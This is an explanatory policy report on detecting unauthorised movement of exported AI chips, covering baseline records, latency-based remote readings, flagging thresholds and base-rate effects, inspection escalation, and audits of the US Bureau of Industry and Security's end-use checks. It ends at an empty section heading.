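# Detecting unauthorised movement of AI chips: recorded baselines, remote readings and site inspections

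## What is being detected, and the parts of a baseline-and-audit scheme

A baseline-and-audit scheme is a proposed way for a regulator to check that AI chips stay where it has authorised them to be. When a data centre installs the chips, someone records which ones are there and what the site's remote measurements normally look like. This record is the baseline. The regulator then repeats the measurements, called readings, on a schedule and sends inspectors to sites whose readings no longer match the baseline. The scheme aims to catch diversion (the movement of controlled chips to a place or holder the regulator has not authorised) without inspecting every site all year round.

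### The hardware, and why a regulator cares where it is

Most AI chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), processors that carry out huge numbers of simple calculations at the same time. Training or running an AI model consists mostly of such calculations. Data centre operators buy GPUs in servers, computers that typically hold eight GPUs each, and stack the servers in racks, cabinets roughly the height of a person. A data centre is a building full of these racks, with the power and cooling to run them.

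If one million controlled chips were spread evenly over 140 data centres, each site would hold about 7,100 chips, or nearly 900 eight-chip servers. The hardware is valuable for its size. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025), a working paper for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), cites a smuggled order of about 2,400 Nvidia H100 chips priced at $120 million, which is about $50,000 a chip or $400,000 a server. Smugglers have shipped such hardware under labels such as tea or toys.

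The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces the restrictions. But a company in Malaysia can import a server lawfully and send it on to Shenzhen a month later, so whether the control works depends on where the server is long after the sale.

Which places count as authorised also keeps changing. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, recount that the Trump administration agreed in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers, and that by May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia says it has since halted H200 shipments to China. If the chips had shipped, an H200 in Shanghai might have been legal in one building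 but contraband in the next. Under rules like these, the regulator needs a list of where each chip may be, because checking only that a chip is not in China would be too crude.

Avellar and Grunewald (2026) argue in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that the same methods could one day also help monitor international agreements on AI, and that export controls are a chance to test them first.

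Avellar and Grunewald also separate three questions: where a chip is, who has acquired or has access to it, and what they do with it. A baseline-and-audit scheme deals with location. A chip can sit in its authorised rack in Kuala Lumpur and pass every check while a Chinese laboratory rents it over the internet. The Commerce Department issued an interim rule on 16 November 2026 to address this remote access, and enforcing it takes different tools, such as checks on a cloud company's customers.

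### Four ways for chips to go missing

Smugglers usually move chips through a third country. In Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, Erich Grunewald describes how a shell company or distributor in a country like Malaysia imports the chips legally, someone relabels them and ships them to China, and the shell company disappears. Shipments range from a handful of GPUs to 10,000. A monitoring scheme has four events to detect in this process, and they leave different traces.

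An exporter may ship chips that never arrive and that no data centre ever switches on. Remote readings are no use here, because a chip in a crate has no network connection. The only trace is a shipping record with no matching baseline, so the scheme needs a deadline for recording a baseline for every exported chip. Grunewald and Fist suggest that chip designers ask buyers to verify their chips' location within a month of the shipping date.

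All the chips at a site may be moved together. The $120 million order is the best-documented example. According to reporting by The Information that Grunewald and Fist summarise, a broker helped the Chinese buyer set up a Malaysian shell company, with its own website and email address, and rented space in a Malaysian data centre to house the GPUs in case Nvidia staff came to inspect. Some weeks later the GPUs were sent to China. A single visit during those weeks would have found the GPUs in place. Regular readings should be more likely to detect such a move, since 2,400 chips would have stopped replying at about the same time.

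A careful smuggler would probably move only part of the stock and keep the rest working on site. Grunewald and Fist reason that a cloud company acting as a front might have to keep as much as half of its chips, because shipping out too many would give it away through low power consumption, a lack of maintenance requests or a lack of customers. Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud provider, may be such a case. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) quotes press reports that Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, while Nvidia catalogued equipment equivalent to some 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. In November 2026 the Commerce Department put the company on its Entity List, which restricts exports to the firms named there. Nobody has proved that the other 50,000 went to China, and it is unclear from the two totals whether those chips left the sites or never reached them. A baseline recorded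 on the day of installation would have settled whether they arrived.

Finally, someone may replace genuine chips with dummies to hide one of the other events. A 2026 indictment alleges that three men affiliated with Super Micro, an American server builder, used non-working replica servers with copied serial-number stickers to stand in for equipment already shipped to China. Substitution works against an inspector who only reads stickers, but much less well against a remote check that requires a cryptographic response from the chip, because a non-working server can't produce one.

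### How much of it happens

Smugglers have the best figures, so every public number here is a modelled estimate. Grunewald and Fist estimate that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips reached China illegally in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. In the illustrative fleet, the median would be equivalent to emptying about twenty of the 140 data centres in a year.

The estimate comes from a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws a random value for each uncertain input and collects the results. The simulation covers two routes. In the first, many small vendors in China sell chips bought through shell companies. The number of vendors ranges from 38 to 150, centred on the roughly 70 that Wall Street Journal reporters found advertising online, and each sells between 17 and 1,000 chips a month. In the second, one to ten cloud companies act as fronts, each buying 10,000 to 100,000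 chips a year and diverting 40 to 99 percent of them.

The simulation assigns a 75 percent chance that only the small-vendor route was in use, a 20 percent chance that both routes were, and about a 5 percent chance that the whole framework is wrong. Most of its estimate therefore comes from the small vendors. The geometric midpoints of the ranges are about 75 vendors and 130 chips per vendor per month, which give about 118,000 chips a year, most of the published median. The estimate depends heavily on sales per vendor, even though the top of that range is nearly sixty times the bottom.

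In April 2026, Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, published a newer estimate that a total of 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled through the end of 2025, with a 90 percent interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. One H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one H100, so a newer, more powerful chip counts as more than one. Epoch AI's median estimates for the number of physical chips smuggled are 169,000 in 2024 and 280,000 in 2025.

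Epoch AI's 2024 figure is close to the one from CNAS, but this is weaker confirmation than it looks. Epoch AI combines two calculations. One estimates sales inside China, and takes its range of vendors for 2024 and much of its method from Grunewald and Fist. The other starts from alleged cases of diversion, about 157,000 chips in all, and scales them up to account for undetected cases. More than four-fifths of those chips come from two sets of allegations, involving Super Micro and Megaspeed. The scaling depends on the share of smuggling that has come to light, which Epoch AI puts anywhere from 10 to 80 percent.

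Customs records give a separate, rough check. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Trade statistics can also disagree for innocent reasons, and Malaysia is only one of several diversion routes. Still, it seems fairly safe to say that at least tens of thousands of chips are diverted each year. A scheme that could detect only the loss of an entire data centre would miss much of this.

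### The scheme, step by step

The scheme's steps repeat in a cycle. The work could fall to BIS, the exporter (often the chip's designer or a server builder), or an accredited auditor, which would be a private firm approved by BIS to inspect chips. No accreditation system exists yet. The division of labour below mostly follows Avellar and Grunewald.

| Step | Who could do it |
|---|---|
| Register the chips | BIS keeps the list; exporters and owners report to it |
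| Record the baseline | The site's operator supplies the inventory; BIS or an accredited auditor confirms it |
| Take readings | The chip designer runs the servers; the exporter or operator starts the exchange when BIS asks |
| Compare and flag | BIS, or the exporter with a duty to tell BIS |
| Inspect | BIS or an accredited auditor |
| Update the baseline or open a case | An auditor can recommend; BIS decides |

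Registration means keeping a central list of chips' serial numbers, owners and authorised locations. The licence applications and export filings BIS already holds are a poor substitute because they show cumulative shipments, not what is at a site now. Grunewald and Fist have drafted a rule that would supply data for such a list. An owner who moves or sells more than 100 controlled chips within three months, where a foreign place or party is involved, would have to report the serial numbers, the new owner and the new address by the end of the following month. Their draft defines a "location change" as any move between physical addresses, including between two buildings of the same company, but not moving racks within one hall. Under the 100-chip threshold, an owner could move twelve eight-chip servers, or 96 chips, every quarter without reporting to BIS.

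For one of the 7,100-chip sites, the baseline would hold the serial numbers and rack positions, an attestation from each chip (a cryptographic proof of its identity, made with a secret key stored inside it), and a stretch of ordinary readings. A mistake at this step does more damage than at any other, because later readings can only reveal change. If a tenth of the racks held dummies on the first day and nobody checked the operator's inventory before recording it, those racks would keep matching the baseline until someone looked inside. That is a good reason to have a person on site at installation, with the chips powered on. Avellar and Grunewald note that people can forge serial numbers, and that attestation is a stronger but slower check.

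The reading that needs the least equipment at the site is the time a chip takes to reply to a landmark server, a trusted computer at a known location. Because no signal travels faster than light, the reply time sets a maximum distance between the chip and the server. Power meters and cameras could supply other readings.

Software then compares each reading with the baseline and raises a flag if the difference exceeds a set threshold or if an expected reading doesn't arrive. Missing readings deserve as much attention as odd ones, since a chip in transit sends no readings. Lowering the threshold catches more diversions but also disturbs more honest operators.

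A flag does not always require a site visit. Avellar and Grunewald suggest running timing measurements continuously and following up with a video or on-site inspection when something looks wrong. In a video inspection, the auditor tells the site's staff, without warning, where to take the camera and which rack to open. On site, inspectors check the serial numbers of a random sample against the records, look for tampered labels and, after the Super Micro allegations, test that the equipment runs.

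Often the explanation will be that a chip failed and was replaced. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 GPUs at an American supercomputing centre, whose operators replaced about 0.45 percent of them a year. At that rate, each illustrative site would replace about 32 chips a year and the whole fleet about 4,500, and every replacement would be a real departure from the baseline. Once an inspector or auditor accepts the explanation, the new chip is added to the record and monitoring continues. An obvious way to hide a theft is to report the stolen chip as broken, so someone should ask to see the broken chip. If the explanation is unsatisfactory, BIS opens a case. Exporters and auditors can report what they find, but they cannot impose penalties.

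### Whether anyone runs such a scheme

Nobody appears to run the whole baseline-and-audit loop, which is a proposal assembled from parts that exist separately or have at least been prototyped. Nvidia has the closest thing in operation. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that on 30 November 2026 the company said it would require neoclouds (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software to verify the identity and location of their chips. Nvidia also said it would keep checking customer sites in person after delivery. The software already monitors more than 100,000 GPUs, a tenth of the illustrative fleet.

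Nvidia has remote readings and site visits, but it has not announced any rule for using odd readings to decide who gets a visit. Without that link, the two are separate checks. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) adds that Nvidia has given neither a start date nor the exact method for checking location during audits. Nvidia would also be in the awkward position of policing its own customers.

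Congress may make part of this compulsory through the Chip Security Act, which would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad. In *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, Eastland reported in early December 2026 that the last lawmaker whose approval was needed had agreed to include the act in the annual defence bill, which had yet to pass. The version of the act introduced in May 2025 also required exporters to tell BIS if any chip stopped confirming that it was outside the countries of concern, a provision that would make the flagging step a legal requirement.

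## How a remote reading leads to an inspection

To choose which sites to visit, the regulator needs a detailed baseline and a rule for deciding which departures from it are worth following up, because readings vary from week to week even when nobody touches the chips. The illustrative fleet of one million chips at 140 sites helps show how such a rule would behave. All figures for that fleet are calculated from assumed numbers.

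### What the baseline should contain

Alongside the serial numbers, rack map and attestations, the baseline should record the average reading under normal conditions, how much readings usually vary, and how many chips fail to respond in an ordinary week. Avellar and Grunewald also propose that the company hand over its facility layout and its shipping and receiving logs, and that auditors take timestamped, geotagged photographs of the equipment they check.

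Most operators do not currently have to keep such records. Avellar and Grunewald note that BIS's general record-keeping rules do not cover inventory logs. BIS does require logs and a report every six months from Data Center Validated End Users, which are data centres it has approved in advance to receive controlled chips.

If the baseline were copied from the operator's own list without checks, it would include any mistakes and lies in that list. Nuclear treaties deal with the same problem by making governments declare what they hold and sending inspectors to check. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, argues that even a false declaration helps, because detailed lies are easier to expose. If Russia reports how many missiles it keeps at each base, a visit to one base can prove the report false, whereas disproving a national total would require knowing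 about many bases. A rack map has the same advantage, because an operator who lists chips it doesn't have must give each one a location that an inspector can check.

Attestation on the day of installation does not prove that a chip is in the rack, because a genuine chip in another building could respond over the network in place of a dummy. The inspector could largely rule this out by restarting some servers and checking whether the eight chips listed for each one stop responding. If a tenth of the servers were dummies, restarting 30 at random would have about a 96 percent chance of including at least one.

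An operator could also tamper with the normal range. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describes how an operator can lengthen reply times by sending traffic along a roundabout route. Doing this on and off while the inspector records the baseline could make ordinary variation look much larger than it is, so a later move would look normal. Comparing the chips' reply times with those of a trusted computer on a different network in the same city should expose the crudest versions of this trick.

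### The simplest flagging rule

IAPS suggests that a sudden change in a chip's usual reply time could mean that someone has moved it. The simplest way to turn this into a rule is to flag a reading x if

|x − μ| > kσ

where μ is the baseline mean, σ is the baseline standard deviation (a measure of how far readings usually fall from the mean) and k is a number the regulator chooses. Suppose a site's chips usually reply in 8 milliseconds, with a standard deviation of 0.5. With k = 2, the regulator would flag anything below 7 or above 9 milliseconds. With k = 3, it would flag anything below 6.5 or above 9.5.

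In the illustrative fleet, each site produces one summary reading a week, such as the median reply time of its chips, for a total of 7,280 readings a year. If readings from honest sites follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), about 4.55 percent of them will fall more than two standard deviations from the mean (k = 2) and 0.27 percent more than three (k = 3). That gives about 331 false flags a year at k = 2 and about 20 at k = 3. An honest site could expect two or three flags a year at k = 2 and one about every seven years at k = 3.

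Applying the rule to each chip separately would be unworkable, because a million chips would produce 52 million readings a year, and about 140,000 of them would be false flags even at k = 3. But a site-wide median could miss a partial removal, since it would hardly change if someone took away a third of the chips and left the rest running. The regulator therefore has to count the replies as well as time them.

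A stricter rule also misses more moves. Suppose someone moves all of a site's chips, and the new location shifts the reading by four standard deviations, from 8 to 10 milliseconds in the example. Ordinary variation will sometimes bring the reading back inside the normal range, so a single reading catches the move 98 percent of the time at k = 2 and 84 percent at k = 3. This difference matters less over repeated readings, because the chips stay at the new location. By the second weekly reading, the k = 3 rule would have caught about 97 percent of such moves.

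Small shifts take longer to detect. If a move changes the reading by only one standard deviation, the k = 3 rule takes about 30 weeks to reach an even chance of detecting it. An operator can also make a move harder to detect by tampering with the baseline. If the recorded standard deviation is twice the true one, a single reading at k = 3 has only about a 2 percent chance of detecting the move from 8 to 10 milliseconds, instead of 84 percent.

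### Why most flags lead to honest sites

Suppose three of the 140 sites divert chips in a year, and the rule eventually flags all three. At k = 2, the regulator has 331 false flags and three real ones. If it sent inspectors after every flag, they would find a diversion on about 1 percent of visits and would probably stop taking flags seriously. At k = 3, they would find one on three of 23 visits, or 13 percent. When few sites cheat, false flags outnumber real ones even though the rule is seldom wrong about any particular reading, which statisticians call the base-rate effect.

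If the regulator waits for two weekly readings in a row outside the k = 2 range before acting, false flags drop to about 15 a year. This assumes that chance variation in one week is unrelated to variation in the next.

| Rule (illustrative fleet) | False flags a year | Chance of catching a shift of four standard deviations | Share of flagged visits that find a diversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| k = 2, one reading | 331 | 98% | 1% |
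| k = 3, one reading | 20 | 84%, or 97% after two weeks | 13% |
| k = 2, two readings in a row | 15 | 96%, after two weeks | 17% |

On these assumptions, the repeat rule raises fewer false flags than k = 3 and catches nearly as many moves within two weeks. But it never flags a move on the first reading, and a week's delay is long enough to ship servers abroad. The regulator could shorten the delay by taking the repeat reading a day or two after the first.

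### How real readings break the assumptions

The arithmetic assumes that readings follow a bell curve and that each week's errors are independent, but real readings probably meet neither assumption. In *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*, Cui, Ranjan and colleagues (2025) analysed faults on Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois. Their records cover hardware failures, not reply times, but they show how uneven data centre faults can be. Recovering a failed server took about 18 minutes on average, yet one recovery took 23 hours, and one memory error persisted for 17 days during testing because no monitoring prompted anyone to reset the GPU. A few faulty GPUs also caused many of the errors, and the average time between errors nearly tripled when the researchers excluded them.

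Extremes like these add the most false flags when the threshold is strict. Statisticians often model data with frequent extremes using Student's t distribution, which looks like a bell curve with fatter tails. With three degrees of freedom (a very fat-tailed version) and the same standard deviation as before, the illustrative fleet would have about 101 false flags a year at k = 3, five times as many as with a bell curve. At k = 2 the number would hardly change, at about 295. A regulator that chose k = 3 by assuming a bell curve might therefore underestimate its inspectors' workload.

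Long faults make repeat readings less useful too. If a broken network link distorts Monday's reading and nobody fixes the link until Thursday, a second reading on Tuesday will have the same error. The repeat has to come after most faults have cleared. On Delta's figures, waiting an hour would be enough for a typical failure and two days would outlast the 23-hour one, but neither would have helped with the 17-day error.

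A baseline built from too few readings causes a similar problem. If the inspector estimates the mean and standard deviation from only ten readings, the k = 3 rule produces about 137 false flags a year on average instead of 20, even when the readings follow a bell curve. Hourly readings over a few days would quickly provide more data but would miss slower changes, such as the difference between a quiet week and a busy one. A sensible compromise might be to take frequent readings for the first two or three months and treat flags from that period with more caution.

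IAPS warns that a data centre's new internet connection, or a shift in how networks link up, can permanently change a chip's reply time even if the chip hasn't moved. Landmark servers can help to distinguish a network change from a moved chip if they also time one another. When replies between two landmarks slow down in the same week as replies from a site, the network is the likelier cause. If only the site's replies change, the regulator should ask why.

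### When a reading doesn't arrive

An operator who has moved some chips may block their replies to avoid revealing the move. IAPS counts chips that stop reporting their location among those behaving suspiciously. It also suggests a limit on how slow a reply can be, because past a certain delay the regulator can no longer rule out that the chip is in a restricted place.

But the regulator can't treat every chip that stops responding as stolen. Cui and colleagues found that Delta's A100 servers were available about 99.4 percent of the time and its H100 servers about 99.3 percent. At those rates, an illustrative site of 7,100 chips would have roughly 43 to 50 out of action at any moment, so a rule that flagged each one would flag every site every week.

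A workable rule would depend on both how many chips fail to respond and for how long. At 99.3 percent availability, about six of the site's nearly 900 servers would be down at a typical reading. If servers fail independently, three standard deviations above that is about 14 servers, or 112 chips, which could be the threshold for flagging the site immediately. Removing the some 2,400 chips in the $120 million order would have emptied a third of such a site, far exceeding the threshold. Someone who took five servers would stay under it, so the regulator also needs a rule for individual chips. It could require a separate explanation for any chip that misses two weekly readings in a row, since few ordinary faults last that long.

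A whole site can also stop responding for innocent reasons. Delta's operators announced eight system-wide outages over the 855 days that Cui and colleagues studied. Network problems caused three, file system errors two, maintenance two, and a tornado that disturbed the power supply one. At the same rate, the 140 illustrative sites would have about 480 outages a year, although many would fall between weekly readings. The regulator can confirm a tornado from the news and a network failure with the network provider. A maintenance shutdown is harder to check from outside, and it would be a convenient time for an operator to remove servers. Operators should have to give notice of planned shutdowns, and every chip should attest again as soon as the power comes back.

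### Updating the baseline without hiding a theft

Honest operators also replace chips routinely. The replacement rate of 0.45 percent a year, or about 32 chips at a 7,100-chip site, comes from Cui and colleagues and is based on only six replacements. Delta's operators replaced four of 448 A100s in 895 days and two of 608 H100s in 146 days. The separate rates are about 0.36 and 0.82 percent a year, or 26 and 58 chips at the illustrative site. With so few replacements, the statistical uncertainty on the combined rate runs from roughly 12 to 69 chips a year. A commercial data centre that runs its chips harder might have a different rate.

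A thief could exploit this uncertainty. Suppose the regulator expects 32 replacements and flags a site only when it reports more than 49, which is about three standard deviations above the expected number. An operator with 32 real failures could also report 17 working chips as broken and sell them. At the smuggling price of about $50,000 a chip, they would be worth $850,000 a year, and the count of replacements would not reveal the theft. The threshold would also flag many honest sites if H100s fail at Delta's early rate. The regulator would need to collect its own failure figures for each chip model before relying on such a threshold.

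A baseline that updates itself would be worse. Monitoring software often recalculates the normal level from the last few weeks of data, so if an operator removed 20 chips a week, the baseline would gradually fall with the number of chips. Each week's loss would be too small to stand out from the 43 to 50 chips that are ordinarily out of action. After a year, 1,040 chips, about 15 percent of the total, would be gone without any week having looked unusual.

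To prevent this, the regulator should keep the original baseline unchanged and add each accepted change as a separate entry, with the old and new serial numbers, the reason and who approved it. Software can then compare each inventory reading with the baseline plus the approved changes. It can also add up small losses over many months, which would expose an operator who removes 20 chips a week. Likewise, the normal range of reply times should change only when someone has established why the readings changed.

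Approving an entry should require evidence about both chips. The new chip can attest, but the old one often can't because it no longer works. All four of the A100s that Delta's operators replaced, for example, had failed to boot. An inspector has little way to identify a dead chip except by its serial number, which someone could forge. The operator could return the chip to its manufacturer, whose engineers are better able to recognise it, or lock it away until the next visit. Baker suggests a mandatory storage period before chips go for destruction, long enough that they would be obsolete or unusable if stolen on the way. He also proposes a minimum time between a chip's arrival at a site and its departure, so that an operator can't always claim to have just shipped out the chip an inspector asks to see.

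### From a query to a visit

Because most flags will be false, the regulator should start with the easiest check that could explain one. It can repeat the reading and ask the operator for the maintenance record, the serial numbers involved or a notice from the network provider. If the answer doesn't explain the flag, an auditor can ask for a video check. Avellar and Grunewald would have staff hold up a code the auditor has just given them, as evidence that the video is live. They still rate video below a visit, partly because software can now generate a convincing false feed.

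They also propose an alternative to video, in which the regulator names particular chips and gives the owner 24 to 48 hours to send them to a nearby American embassy or consulate. The short deadline makes it hard to bring a chip back from another country in time. This would be weaker evidence than video that a chip had been in the right building, or that the thousands of other chips were still there.

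An on-site inspection is the last step for ordinary flags. Suppose that in the illustrative fleet a query clears 80 percent of the false flags at k = 2, and a video check clears 80 percent of those that remain. The 331 false flags would then lead to about 66 video checks and 13 visits. But each step also gives an operator that has diverted chips a chance to explain the flag away. If each step wrongly clears a tenth of real diversions, then on average 2.4 of the three diverting sites would be visited, and about 15 percent of visits would find a diversion. These clearance rates are guesses, but they suggest that the looser k = 2 threshold with cheap early checks could need fewer visits than the k = 3 rule on its own.

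Queries also warn the operator, who could use a week of correspondence to refill an emptied rack with dummies or with genuine servers borrowed from another site. The regulator should therefore send inspectors straight away when a flag suggests a large diversion, such as a third of a site's chips no longer responding all at once, or when the same site keeps producing flags with plausible excuses. Inspectors should also give little notice. Baker writes that the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities, normally had to give 24 hours' notice of certain inspections, but only two hours in countries that accepted a stronger agreement. Moving several hundred servers back into place within two hours would be very difficult.

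### Why some visits must stay random

If inspectors visited only sites with flagged readings, an operator who could keep the readings normal would never be inspected. An operator could do this by putting dummies into the original baseline, or by learning how much change the rule allows and staying just within it. Baker makes a similar point about nuclear inspections, where random sampling saves inspectors effort without letting a government know in advance which items will go unchecked.

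The regulator also needs random visits to find out whether its flagging rule works. If it makes 20 visits to flagged sites and finds three diversions, it learns something about how often its flags are false, but nothing about diversions that raised no flag. Within the scheme, only visits to unflagged sites chosen at random can give an unbiased estimate of how many diversions it misses. The number of random visits needed depends on how rare the regulator thinks undetected diversion is and how soon it wants an estimate. The selection should include sites whose readings show nothing unusual, because a skilled smuggler would try to produce such readings.

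## United States checks on exported goods, and an inspection that was allegedly faked

The United States already sends officials abroad to check on exported goods, though without baselines or remote readings. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) calls these visits end-use checks. A visit before the goods leave is a pre-licence check, and a visit afterwards is a post-shipment verification. According to its *Annual Report to Congress*, BIS completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries in fiscal year 2025 (October 2024 to September 2025). All but 54 were post-shipment verifications. The checks cover every kind of product BIS controls, not only AI chips.

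### How a post-shipment verification runs

A verification starts when an export compliance specialist, a BIS analyst, searches shipping records, licence files and intelligence reports for risky shipments. According to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement* (2026), the specialist then tries to get documents from the exporter, such as the licence, the invoice and product photos. The specialist also tells the foreign government, the company or both that a visit is coming.

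An export control officer arranges the visit with the local US embassy, checks whether the goods are there and being used as declared, and recommends a rating. In countries that no officer covers, special agents travel from the United States. A supervisor decides the final rating.

| Rating | What it means | What BIS staff should do next |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable | The buyer is using the goods as the licence and regulations allow | Nothing |
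| Unfavourable | There are signs of diversion, unauthorised use or another violation | Put the parties on an internal watch list and open an investigative lead |
| Unverified | The officer could not complete the check | Put the parties on the watch list and consider naming them on the Unverified List, which brings closer scrutiny of their shipments |

An unverified rating is ambiguous, like a missing reading. The buyer may have refused to cooperate or given a false address, or the officer may simply have failed to get into the building. Putting the buyer on the watch list makes sense in either case, because a smuggler would prefer an incomplete check to a failed one.

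For chips, the advance notice is a weakness because it gives an operator time to refill emptied racks. The officer can check that the building holds the right number of servers, but without a record from the day of installation, it would be harder to tell whether they are the ones that arrived a year ago.

### Verifications that BIS never finished

The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement Efforts* (2026), published in June, examined how BIS had handled its verifications in China and Hong Kong. Auditors used BIS's case system to identify all 642 post-shipment verifications approved for goods sent there in fiscal years 2020 to 2024. They checked whether staff had finished each one on time and taken the required follow-up steps, and interviewed a specialist and supervisors about the late ones.

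Over the same five years, the United States recorded 9,349,553 exports to China and Hong Kong, so BIS selected about one in 14,600. The number of verifications ranged from 62 in 2022 to 238 in 2023. BIS has reasonably objected to this kind of comparison, because most American exports are outside its authority and many others, such as farm products, pose little security risk. The ratio shows how few visits BIS makes, but it doesn't measure the share of risky shipments that BIS checks, let alone the share of AI chips.

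The auditors found that 99 of the 642 verifications (about 15 percent) were still open in the case system, including 23 that officers had never carried out. The goods in those 23 cases were worth about $1.75 million in total, enough to buy only four smuggled AI servers at $400,000 each. BIS had the types of goods redacted from the public version of the audit, so outsiders can't tell whether they included chips.

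In most of the other 76 checks, the visit had taken place, but the specialist had not rated the result and sent it to a supervisor. BIS guidance gives specialists ten days to do this for a favourable result and five for any other. Half of the 76 had been open for more than a year, and eight for at least two years. Because of the delays, specialists opened no investigative lead in five cases, and in 13 they left Chinese parties with unsatisfactory results off the watch list. Those parties could have applied for new licences without the extra screening that the list is meant to bring.

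The auditors blamed a lack of supervision. BIS's case system can't alert anyone to overdue checks, so supervisors had to open the records one at a time to find them. BIS managers learned about the backlog only from the audit. BIS plans a broader overhaul of its information technology but has no plans to add alerts to the existing system.

BIS accepted both of the audit's recommendations, that supervisors should routinely track verifications and report on them to the head of enforcement. But it rejected the finding that its enforcement was inadequate, arguing that end-use checks are only part of that work. The inspector general replied that these checks are the main way BIS verifies that goods have not been diverted. The inspector general's point matters more for a baseline-and-audit scheme, because a flag is useful only if someone follows it up.

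### How BIS chooses what to check

The audit published in May 2026 covered enforcement of export controls on Russia and Belarus in fiscal years 2022 and 2023. BIS made 2,988 end-use checks in those two years, or about 1,500 a year, and 676 of them related mainly to Russia or Belarus. The Office of Inspector General examined 157 of the 676 and interviewed the eight specialists who had chosen them.

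The specialists had no common method. BIS issues guidelines on which exports count as high-risk, but most of the eight did not say they used them, and one was not familiar with the guidelines. One specialist searched transactions from the past 12 months, while another went back as far as five years. None carried out a risk assessment, and they kept no records of the analysis behind their choices. They worked largely by hand, using spreadsheets and searching through millions of shipping records.

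Record-keeping after the visits was also poor. Specialists had left shipping records or other evidence out of the case system for 111 of the 157 checks, and for seven they could find no supporting documents, not even the officer's trip report. The auditors included every check with an unfavourable or unverified rating, where evidence matters most, and only 25 favourable ones, so the proportion may not hold for BIS's checks in general.

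Follow-up was also inconsistent. Of the 38 unfavourable checks, seven had no investigative lead. Of the 94 unverified checks, specialists added the parties to the watch list on time in only 26 cases and never added them in 15. The longest delay was 706 days. BIS attributed this partly to the heavy workload after Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

BIS defended its record by pointing out that almost 20 percent of the Russia and Belarus checks (132 of 676) ended in an unfavourable or unverified rating, which it took as evidence that the checks work. But in 94 of those 132 cases, the officer could not complete the check. The other 38, less than 6 percent of all the checks, showed signs of a violation. Neither percentage measures how much diversion BIS missed, because specialists picked shipments they already suspected, not a random sample.

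In 2020, the inspector general had already found that specialists used different methods and that some checks stayed open for years. BIS agreed to write standard procedures, but the guides it produced only explained how to enter data into the case system.

The inspector general also asked BIS to work out how many high-risk shipments it should check. BIS refused, arguing that an arbitrary target would push officers to rush. A quota might also lead officers to visit the easiest buyers, but without an estimate of how many checks it needs, BIS can't tell Congress how many officers would be enough.

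### Staff and money

BIS has grown quickly since those checks took place, and the administration wants it to grow much more.

| | Fiscal 2025 | Fiscal 2026 | Fiscal 2027 (requested) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of BIS | $191 million | $235 million | $450 million |
| Enforcement unit | $87 million | $122 million | $301 million |
| Enforcement positions | 247 (fiscal 2024) | 299 | 669 |
| Enforcement officials abroad | 12 (June 2025) | 25 | 65 |

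The 2025 total follows from Export Compliance Daily's *House Funding Bill Backs Big Budget Boost for BIS* (2025), which compared it with a proposed $303 million for 2026. Congress settled on $235 million, which Torres's *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)* (2026) compares with the $450 million request. Kessler (2026), the head of BIS, gave the House Foreign Affairs Committee the enforcement figures for 2026 and 2027 in *FY27 BIS Budget*. The $87 million for 2025 comes from *Strengthening Export Control Enforcement*, the testimony of Peters (2026) as head of the enforcement unit.

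The 2026 budget raised enforcement funding by about 40 percent, although the administration had asked for a 123 percent increase. The 2027 request would more than double funding if Congress agrees.

The number of officials abroad matters most for site visits. In fiscal years 2022 and 2023, BIS had 11 export control officers and one analyst in ten locations. It had 12 officers by June 2025, according to Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025). Kessler's figure of 25 a year later may include other enforcement staff or funded but unfilled posts, so the number of inspectors may not have doubled.

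Export control officers made about 88 percent of the checks in fiscal 2025, or roughly 1,620. If there were 12 officers all year, each made about 135 checks on average, or more than two a week, in addition to travelling and writing reports. If checking a data centre took no longer than an average check, visiting each of the 140 sites in the illustrative fleet once would take one officer about a year. A data centre check would probably take much longer, given the number of chips at each site.

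It is also hard to judge whether BIS is requesting the right number of staff. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in 2025 that BIS had not made a long-term workforce plan since 2016. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Needs Better Communication About Export Licenses With Other Agencies, GAO Says* adds that BIS gave GAO no analysis of how it chose the staff numbers in its annual requests.

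### More flags for the same staff

Remote readings would help BIS search for targets, which specialists now do mostly by hand. But they would also create more follow-up work, and Kessler told Congress that enforcement officials already have more cases and leads than they can handle.

Suppose BIS applied the k = 2 rule to the illustrative fleet, which would produce 331 false flags and three real ones a year. If it left the same share of flags open as it did of its verifications in China and Hong Kong, about 50 of the 334 would still be open at the time of an audit. If the open flags were a random selection, they would have about a 40 percent chance of including at least one of the three real diversions. A lower threshold would make this worse.

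The regulator should therefore choose a threshold partly by how many flags its staff can close in a week. Each flag also needs a named person responsible, a deadline, and an automatic alert to a supervisor when the deadline passes. Hiring more officers would not by itself have closed most of the 76 late verifications in the June audit, since the visits had already happened and only paperwork remained. An alert might have closed them at much lower cost.

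### Records that approved data centres must keep

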